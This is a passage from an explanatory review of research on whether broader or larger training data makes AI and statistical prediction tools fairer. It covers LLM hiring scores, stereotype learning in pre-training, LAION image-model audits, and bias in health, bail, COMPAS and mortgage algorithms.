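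The third test used photographs of everyday objects in 289 homes across 54 countries. Goyal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Accuracy in low-income homes was 48.3% for the model trained on ImageNet and 59.5% for the one trained on Instagram pictures. In high-income homes, it was 77.9% and 86.0%. Whether the Instagram model was fairer depends on the measure. The researchers emphasize the relative gains in accuracy, which were 23% for low-income homes and 10% for high-income homes. In percentage points, the gap narrowed only from 29.6 to 26.5. The relative gap in errors widened, because errors fell by 22% in low-income homes and 37% in high-income homes, which raised the error rate in low-income homes from 2.3 to 2.9 times that in high-income homes.

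### General-purpose models against one trained for hiring

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) found that Match Score, a model trained only on hiring records, judged job applicants more fairly than general-purpose LLMs did. This suggests that breadth of training data isn't what matters most for fairness. All four authors work for Eightfold, which owns Match Score.

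The researchers gave Match Score and nine LLMs about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, after removing names and other personal details from the résumés. Each model scored the candidate's fit, and the researchers treated a score at or above that model's median as a selection. They measured accuracy against what happened to the candidate, counting outcomes such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire as success. Their main accuracy measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so random scoring would get 0.5.

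The table gives the results for Match Score and six of the LLMs. Each impact ratio is that of the least selected group.

| Model | AUC | Impact ratio, gender | Impact ratio, race | Impact ratio, race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
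| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the most accurate of the ten models and had the highest ratios for race and for race and gender combined. GPT-4o and o3-mini had higher ratios for gender. DeepSeek R1 was the only LLM to pass the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 for race, and no LLM passed it for race and gender combined.

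The low racial ratios do not mainly reflect a gap between Black and white applicants. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian, 68.5% of white, 65.9% of Black and 59.3% of Native American applicants. Its ratio of 0.774 compares Native American with Asian applicants, while the ratio of Black to white applicants was 0.96. Because the résumés had no names, the study measures adverse impact, not whether a model would treat the same résumé differently under another name. Some of the differences may come from the applicants' experience, and some from wording that hints at their background.

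The comparison also changes several things at once. Match Score had learned from past hiring outcomes, and its developers had built in safeguards against bias. The LLMs, all since superseded, got only a prompt and no training for the task. Anzenberg and colleagues suggest that imbalances in the LLMs' training data likely caused their disparities, but did not test this. To isolate the effect of broader training data, a researcher could train a general-purpose model and a narrow one on the same hiring records with the same safeguards. If employers saw Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview, the recorded outcomes would partly reflect those ratings, which could also inflate its measured accuracy.

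The results are still evidence against the idea that broad training is enough to make a model fair. They don't show whether any of the ten models was fairer than recruiters, because Anzenberg and colleagues reported impact ratios for the models but not for the employers' actual choices. Those choices were in the dataset and served as the measure of success.

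## How broad data teaches stereotypes

Extra examples help most when a group is scarce in the data. Stereotypes are a different problem because a group can appear in millions of documents, but in the same few roles in most of them. More text of that kind only gives a program more evidence linking the group to those roles.

### Why averaging keeps a shared slant

As the earlier formula for averaging showed, adding sources does not reduce an error that they all share. The case most favorable to breadth is one in which the sources have nothing else in common. Suppose that *n* writers rate how well some group does a job, on a 100-point scale. They share a slant of *b* points against the group, and each also errs by an independent amount with variance *s*². The formula then shortens to

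b² + s²/n.

If *b* is 2 points and *s* is 10, the typical error is √(4 + 100) ≈ 10.2 points for one writer and √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.2 points for the average of 100 writers.

The average is far more accurate than one writer but underrates the group more consistently. If individual errors follow a bell curve, 58% of writers rate the group too low and 42% too high. The average of 100 such writers is too low about 98% of the time. A member of the group who deals with many people will meet some who overrate the group, but a program that reproduces a low average will underrate it every time.

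Broader data could still reduce the slant if the new sources lean the other way. Suppose 90% of the text comes from sources that underrate the group by 2 points and 10% from sources that overrate it by 2. The combined text then underrates the group by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points. The improvement depends on which way the added sources lean and how much text they supply, not on the number of sources itself.

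### From word counts to associations

Most text contains no ratings of groups. Language models learn mainly from which words appear together, and a standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words *u* and *v* appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

In an invented collection of 1,000,000 passages, "nurse" appears in 2,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. If the words were unrelated, "nurse" and "she" would share 2,000 × 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 200 passages. They share 800, four times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. "Nurse" and "he" would share 400 passages by chance but share only 200, so their PMI is log₂ 0.5 = −1. The difference of 3 means that, after adjusting for "he" being the more common word, "nurse" appears with "she" 2³ = 8 times as often as with "he".

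A program that predicts the next word does better if it learns this pattern, because "she" is the better guess after a sentence about a nurse. It can learn the pattern even if no passage says that nurses should be women. Most nurses are women, and accurate descriptions of the workforce raise the same counts as prejudice about it. Making the collection ten times as large wouldn't change the PMI if the proportions stayed the same, because every count would grow tenfold.

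*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in over 3 million English documents sampled from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for pre-training. Sentences about Black people contained "unarmed," "brutality," "custody" and "fatally" unusually often. Many of these sentences probably come from reports of police violence and may be sympathetic to the victims, but they still link the group with arrest and death. Among sentences that the researchers' classifier labeled negative toward the group, "terrorist" and "bomb" stood out for Arab people, and "supremacist" and "racists" for white people.

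The researchers then removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. After this, a sentence about Arab people was 46% as likely as before to contain "terrorist", and a sentence about white people was 19% as likely as before to contain "supremacist". Nobody trained a model on the edited text, so the effect on a model's associations is unknown.

The best-known early evidence that programs absorb these patterns is *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. They adapted the Implicit Association Test by replacing reaction time with similarity between lists. For each word *w*, they calculated

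s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words.

They then took the average *s* for one group of words, such as flowers, and subtracted the average for another, such as insects. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of *s* across all the words in both groups. The result, called *d*, is positive if the program links flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects. Embeddings learned from ordinary text reproduced associations that psychologists had found in people, including some with social groups.

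Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for newer models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They caution that the sizes of people's and programs' scores are not directly comparable. A program with half the average human score is not necessarily half as biased, which is a problem for any claim, based on implicit-bias tests, that a model is less biased than people.

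### When stereotypes appear during pre-training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, on two collections of paired sentences. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs about nationality, disability, religion and other characteristics. In one pair, one sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks, and the other says that young people can't. StereoSet has 2,106 pairs about race, profession, gender and religion. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

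In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion adjustable numbers, the scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. Much of the rise came even sooner. In a separate run, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 55.9% at step 10,000 and 57.7% at step 20,000, about 1% of the full schedule. Since the untrained model scored 46.1%, 50% is not an exact neutral point on this test. Larger versions of OLMo 2, and an older model called Pythia, also acquired their stereotypes early.

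General language ability improved over the same period. Across the pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage. The correlation alone is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly.

A more informative test compared the model's preferences with its training text. For the sentence pair describing Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people, the researchers calculated the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" in a sample of the model's training data and subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent." They counted two words as together if they appeared within 40 words of each other. They repeated the calculation for every pair and checked whether the model preferred the stereotype more in the pairs where the text favored it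 more. They also adjusted for word frequency and sentence length, since a model may prefer a sentence just because its words are common.

Before training, there was no correlation between the stereotypes in the models and those in their training text. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both tests. The models had learned stereotypes where their own training text contained them, as they learned to predict language. A model trained on more text after this point would already have these associations, though text with different patterns could in principle still shift them.

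The overall scores changed little in the later stages of training. Yahia and colleagues also tested whether post-training changes how a model produces its preferences. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the group word, which disrupted the cues for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal values one position at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. In three model families, these positions were nearly the same before and after post-training. Values copied from the base model also restored the preference in the post-trained model, and vice versa.

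The strength of the preferences did shift somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed, also depended more on a model's pre-training than on its later instruction data. These results concern associations and reasoning habits, and post-training may affect decisions about people more.

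### Changing the text and training again

A correlation with the training text does not show what would happen if developers changed the text. To find out, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that another research team had trained on different data recipes. Each model had about a billion adjustable numbers and learned from 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All 25 had the same design and amount of training, so only the text differed.

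Models vary partly by chance, because training starts from random numbers and presents the text in random order. To estimate how much, the researchers tested ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines both.

| | CrowS-Pairs, range | CrowS-Pairs, standard deviation | StereoSet, range | StereoSet, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, same text | 48.8% to 52.8% | 1.2 points | 56.6% to 59.5% | 0.8 points |
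| 25 recipes, one seed each | 52.0% to 59.8% | 1.8 points | 59.4% to 63.7% | 1.1 points |

Changing only the random seed produced about two-thirds to three-quarters as much spread in scores as changing the recipe. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size, but it suggests that a difference of a point or two between recipes means little. Scores for single categories are even less reliable. On the 72 CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance, models trained on identical text differed by up to 19 points.

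Removing sources had small and uneven effects. Dolma1.7 includes web pages, Reddit posts, computer code and mathematics. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions. The overall CrowS-Pairs score hardly changed, from 56.2% to 56.3%.

Removing any source from Dolma1.7 raised the stereotype score for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and for religion on StereoSet. This is weak evidence that breadth reduces stereotyping, because both categories are small and every comparison used the same single model trained on the full collection. If that model happened to score low in these categories, every removal would look harmful.

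Quality filters also had different effects on different collections. Keeping only the top 10% of documents according to one quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another, called DCLM-Baseline. The largest drop came from a different classifier, designed to find educational text. A model trained on the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, as ranked by this classifier, scored 52.0%, compared with 59.2% for the unfiltered collection, and the 95% ranges do not overlap. The same filter lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points. The strictest selection thus produced the least stereotyped of the 25 models on CrowS-Pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that breadth reduces stereotypes.

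Developers had also mixed Dolma1.7 and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Dolma1.7 only) | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

A mixture of two collections is broader than either one, so if breadth itself reduced stereotypes, we would expect some mixture to score below both of the collections in it. None does on either test. The CrowS-Pairs scores rise steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline, roughly as a weighted average of the two collections' biases would. The StereoSet scores rise, fall, rise and fall again, but each has a margin of error of about 2 points even before we allow for the seed, so these changes could be chance.

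These recipes are not a strong test of breadth because they differ mainly in which documents they contain and in what proportions, and nearly all of them draw on English web text. The models are also very small by current standards, because training a frontier model 25 times would be far too expensive for this kind of research.

### Larger collections of pictures

Researchers have been able to study dataset size more directly with image models, because an organization called LAION published image collections of very different sizes. Each collection consists of links to web images paired with their captions. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en has 2.3 billion with English captions.

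For *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of the captions. It flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of about 15%. The paper reports an increase of nearly 12%, a cautious figure based on the closest ends of the two margins of error. The larger size may not be the cause of the increase, because LAION had also loosened the filter that rejects captions that match their pictures poorly. *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), a later version of the audit, adds that filtering out pictures rated unsafe for work still leaves some hateful captions.

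The 2023 audit also compared two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each collection. CLIP models learn to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, so they can label a new picture by choosing the caption whose list is closest to the picture's. The researchers gave the models 597 standardized portraits and eight possible labels: "human being," "animal," three species of ape, "thief," "criminal" and "suspicious person."

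The model trained on the smaller collection labeled 18.6% of the portraits "human being", and the one trained on the larger collection labeled 9.4% that way. With the larger collection, the share of Black men labeled "criminal" rose from 14.0% to 77.4%, and the share of Black women rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. Accuracy on a standard object-recognition test also rose, from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have seen an improvement.

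The low rates for "human being" may partly reflect unusual wording, since few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being," and every other option was degrading. The wording does not explain why "criminal" became so much more common for Black men, but that comparison involves only one pair of models, and a different random seed might have given a different result.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the comparison to 14 models and found more mixed results. With more data, models chose the ape labels less often but "criminal" more often. For Black and Latino men, the larger dataset raised the probability of "criminal" in the larger models but lowered it in the smaller ones.

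### Which datasets produce more bias

Ghate and colleagues examined far more models: 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 versions of the association test on each, using words, pictures or both, and obtained 3,406 values of *d*. About 79% pointed in the same direction as the associations that psychologists have found in people. (For gender, that direction is a more pleasant association with women than with men.)

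The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The choice of dataset predicted bias best. Dataset size, model size and model design had no statistically significant effect. An earlier study by other researchers had found less bias with larger datasets, but it covered only nine models.

Ghate and colleagues compared each family of datasets with CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-caption pairs whose creators had replaced people's names in the captions with a generic word for a person. Models trained on LAION data had *d* values about 0.33 higher on average than models trained on CC12M. The difference was largest, at 0.61, for DFN, a collection of pairs that a neural network had selected as the most useful for training. The researchers conclude that filtering data for performance can increase bias.

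Two features of the analysis weaken that conclusion. First, eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, and a model that links flowers with pleasantness more strongly may have learned more about flowers. Second, each dataset has a fixed size, so the regression can separate the effect of size from that of content only where a family of datasets comes in several sizes.

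Filtered data looks much better on a different measure. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models for reliance on misleading shortcuts. In one test, the models had to tell whether celebrities were blond, and each model's score was its accuracy on the combination of hair color and gender it classified least accurately, typically blond men. A model that associates blond hair with women therefore scores badly. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57, and models trained on the largest version of DFN had the highest average, 86.2%.

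DFN was therefore among the best datasets for recognizing people who do not fit a pattern and the worst for associations, possibly because its filter keeps captions that describe their pictures well. Such captions would help a model recognize hair color, but they would also make it easier for the model to learn whatever they say about different groups.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied what in a dataset produces the bias. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the LAION-400M pictures. Compared with the dataset as a whole, pictures whose captions contained crime-related words had a 57% higher share of men, a 51% higher share of Black people, and about three times the share of Middle Eastern people. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

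For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner," the researchers then calculated how often the matching pictures showed women rather than men. They compared this with how strongly CLIP models trained on the collection linked each word with pictures of women or men. In a linear fit, the data's gender imbalances accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in one model's associations, depending on the test photographs. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related LAION data, they accounted for about 64% of the variation in how often the generated people were women.

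These percentages describe how well the data predicts differences between words. They do not mean that balancing the data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias, because the results of a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly. The unexplained part may come from indirect links, such as a word that rarely appears with women but often appears with other words that do. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures matching each word showed people who were not white.

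### Size, composition and breadth

The clearest evidence is on composition, because the 25 text recipes changed the documents while keeping the amount of training constant. The evidence on size is less clear because the two LAION collections also differed in their filters, and Ghate and colleagues could separate size from content only by statistical adjustment. Hardly anyone has varied breadth while holding composition and size constant.

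The closest attempt, *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026), compares English with other languages. It sampled about 500,000 links from the English part of LAION-5B and as many from the multilingual part, and analyzed nearly 80,000 faces from the pictures that could still be downloaded. The mix of people was very similar in the two parts. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces. Men made up 57% to 61% according to one classifier and more than 70% according to another. The multilingual part had slightly more racial variety and more older people, but an even larger majority of men. The classifiers make many mistakes about race, so small differences between the two parts are uncertain.

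Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did not train any models, but the regression by Ghate and colleagues gives a hint about the effect on models. Models trained on Google's WebLI, which has captions in 109 languages, had values of *d* about 0.39 higher than those trained on CC12M, slightly above the figure for LAION. This does not suggest that more languages reduce bias, but the tests were all in English and the datasets differ in many other ways.

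A direct test would keep the model, the filter and the amount of text the same and change only the range of countries, languages and kinds of writers in the training data. It would also need repeated training runs. If the CrowS-Pairs score varies between seeds as much as in the Pythia models, ten runs on each kind of data would measure the difference with a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points (1.96 × √(2 × 1.21² / 10)). The studies described here compare models only with one another, not with people.

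## Prediction tools trained on records of past decisions

Many of the systems that institutions already use to decide about people are statistical tools with no language model, which a developer fits to the institution's own records, such as a court's files or an insurer's claims. The developer chooses one recorded outcome for the tool to predict, called the target or label, and a set of recorded facts to predict it from, called features. The records usually show what the judge, doctor or loan officer decided, so researchers can compare the tool with people.

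More records do not help if the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the one the institution cares about, or if it is missing for everyone who was denied release, a job or a loan.

### A health tool that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors, and they use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. It compared the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' later health and costs. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the program automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

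The developer had left race out of the inputs and trained the tool to predict patients' medical spending. The tool predicted spending with almost no racial bias. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients with the same score $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

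Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes: poorer patients have more trouble reaching a clinic or getting time off work, Black patients trust the health system less, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. Because of this gap, even a tool that predicted spending perfectly would have ranked many Black patients below equally sick White patients. Adding millions of records would have made the tool's spending predictions more accurate without correcting that ranking.

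The researchers used the hospital's data to train new tools that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the tool predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The illness-based tool was worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost-based tool.

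A larger improvement in the same article, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the enrollment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Comparing the two figures shows how far the original tool was from treating equal illness equally. A developer could achieve the 26.7% by giving the tool a new target. HealthExec reports that the researchers also tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

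Developers may be able to catch such a problem before they build a tool. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible prediction targets on a small sample. In a test on the health-cost problem, 1,024 patients (3% of the available data) were enough to identify the least biased of three targets.

### Arrests and hires as stand-ins

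Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known case in hiring. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had developed it using ten years of applications, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's." Past hiring records show whom a company attracted and chose, not necessarily who would have done the job best. The same doubt applies to the measured accuracy of Match Score, the specialized hiring model described earlier.

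In criminal justice, courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only who was arrested again. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains how this can make additional information harmful. In an invented example, two men have four past arrests each. The first lives where police make an arrest for 40% of offenses, so he has probably committed about 10. The second lives where they do so for 20%, so he has probably committed about 20. Suppose people in both places average 15 offenses over the same period, and each man's future number of offenses will be halfway between his own past number and that average.

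| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Past offenses | 10 | 20 |
| Future offenses | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Future arrests | 5 | 3.5 |

A tool that uses only past arrests rates the two men equally. Adding the neighborhood makes the tool better at predicting arrests, but it then rates the first man as the greater risk, although he will commit fewer crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that a developer should leave out a feature that enters the prediction linearly if, with the other features held constant, its correlations with the recorded target and the true outcome have opposite signs. If the target differs from the truth only by independent random error, the usual advice to include every feature still holds.

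The researchers confirmed the pattern with data modeled on the hospital's. They trained two tools to predict cost, one with 150 features and another with only 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller tool found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the program. The results show that adding more facts about each person, as distinct from data on more kinds of people, can reduce both accuracy and fairness when the tool is trained to predict the wrong target. In the criminal case, nobody has a list of true offenses, so a developer has to rely on assumptions about how police make arrests.

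### Outcomes that nobody observed

A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial or commit a crime only if it releases the defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. Similarly, employers have no performance reviews for applicants they turned away, and lenders have no repayment history for loans they refused.

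Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 miss court or get arrested again, while the other 560 cause no trouble. The share of harmless defendants whom judges jail depends on how the 300 jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If 20% of them would have misbehaved, judges jailed 240 of 800 harmless defendants, or 30%. If 60% would have, judges jailed 120 of 680, or about 18%. A million records of the same kind would show very precisely how released defendants behave, but they would not narrow this range. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) makes the same point about racial gaps in judges' false positive rates, where the only unknown is how many people in each group would misbehave if judges released everyone.

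The missing cases can distort a tool's predictions in either direction. If an employer hires members of a group only when they are exceptionally good, those it hires will perform well, and a tool trained on their reviews may overrate the group's other applicants. The recorded outcomes also depend on earlier decisions. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, a defendant who has paid bail has a financial reason to appear in court, so the record shows how that person behaved with money at stake.

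### The New York bail simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than New York City judges. They trained it on the defendants whom judges had released, then used it to rank defendants by risk.

To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and courts assign cases to them almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of defendants and stricter judges 80%, from comparable pools. The researchers can start with the people whom the lenient judges released and let the algorithm jail the riskiest until 80% of the original pool remains free. They know how each of these people behaved, so they can compare the result with the stricter judges' own choices. The algorithm did better in this comparison, but the method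 cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released somebody whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

The main results come from a more ambitious simulation in which the algorithm decided every case. It reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The researchers had to estimate how often jailed defendants would have failed to appear, based on released defendants with similar files. Those estimates are too low if judges noticed warning signs in the courtroom that were not in the files. The lenient-judge comparison does not depend on these estimates, so it is the more convincing evidence that judges misjudge risk, though the size of the possible gain is less certain.

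The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing, but its designers had to choose to limit the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those jailed, because an algorithm that simply ranks people by risk has no such limit. When the researchers added the limit, nearly all of the reduction in crime remained.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because high-scoring Black and white defendants reoffended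 at about the same rate.

Both sides described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why both findings can hold at once, using four quantities measured within each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
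- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool labels *Np*(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. These true positives make up a fraction PPV of everyone labeled high-risk, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. The number of false positives is therefore *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives

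FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial, such as a tool that makes no false positive errors. The table shows an example with 300 people in each group, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
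|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Reoffenders labeled high-risk | 105 | 63 |
| Everyone labeled high-risk | 175 | 105 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high-risk | 70 | 42 |
| People who do not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but by the same equation the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Without that change, if a high-risk label adds 30 days in jail, people in the first group who will never reoffend serve an average of 8 more days than such people in the second (30 × 0.267).

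After filtering, the Broward County data covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, with base rates of recidivism of 51% and 39%. At those base rates, a tool with a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups would have a false positive rate of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the threshold for "high-risk" too low, at a score of 4, but Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at 7.

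The equation also applies to human judges, so a judge whose high-risk verdicts are equally reliable for two groups with different base rates will make unequal errors too. The dispute therefore could not show whether COMPAS was more or less biased than the judges who used it, and neither side's main figures measured those judges. The equation does not account for every gap, since a tool's errors may be more unequal than the base rates require. The base rates count recorded reoffending, so if police arrest Black offenders more often than white ones for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

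### Judges and an algorithm on the same measure

Three economists applied the same measure of discrimination to judges and an algorithm in New York. The measure compares release rates for white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, which is whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released.

Measuring this requires an estimate of what share of defendants in each group would misbehave if judges released everyone. No judge releases everyone, but some come close. The economists plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would misbehave.

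Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates arose because judges treated people with the same misconduct potential differently by race. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means using race to predict a defendant's behavior.

In a companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained an algorithm on the released defendants among 595,186 cases. Its features covered the current charge and criminal history but not race. When they set it to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had, it recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the average gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the total. A simpler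 model had a gap of 6.7 points, so the choice of technique was not the main cause. The gap could arise without race as a feature because the other features were correlated with race.

The gap was concentrated among defendants who would have misbehaved. The published estimates imply that the algorithm would have released about 65% of such white defendants (0.226/0.346) and 49% of such Black defendants (0.213/0.436). Among defendants who would have caused no trouble, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the groups' base rates of misconduct differ, Chouldechova's equation implies that an algorithm whose risk labels are equally reliable for both groups must produce some inequality of this kind. An algorithm can therefore be calibrated and still "discriminate" in this sense, and a reader who considers calibration the right standard may not accept the term.

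The judges' two-thirds and the algorithm's 76% are shares of different totals, so they do not show on their own which discriminated more. Even with race and human emotion removed from the decision, most of the algorithm's racial gap was unexplained by misconduct potential.

Missing outcomes had little effect on the measurement of this gap, since an estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower. Missing outcomes matter more when a developer builds the algorithm. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) measured how the features differed between white and Black defendants with the same potential outcomes and removed those differences. The resulting algorithms no longer discriminated by this measure, and they also predicted misconduct more accurately because the method corrects for the missing outcomes. However, making error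 rates equal still makes the risk labels less equally reliable across groups.

### Mortgages from algorithms and loan officers

Lending allows a comparison of systems that were in use. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied US mortgages securitized by government-backed companies or insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Since these institutions take on most of the risk of default, a lender has little reason to charge one borrower more than another with the same credit risk. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year.

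The researchers then compared traditional lenders with FinTech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms. On loans securitized by the government-backed companies, the two groups had similar racial gaps in interest rates. On FHA loans, FinTech lenders had smaller gaps for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) had reported in an earlier working paper with the same title that FinTech lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders in pricing and not at all in approving loans. The published result gives less support to a general claim that algorithms price loans more fairly.

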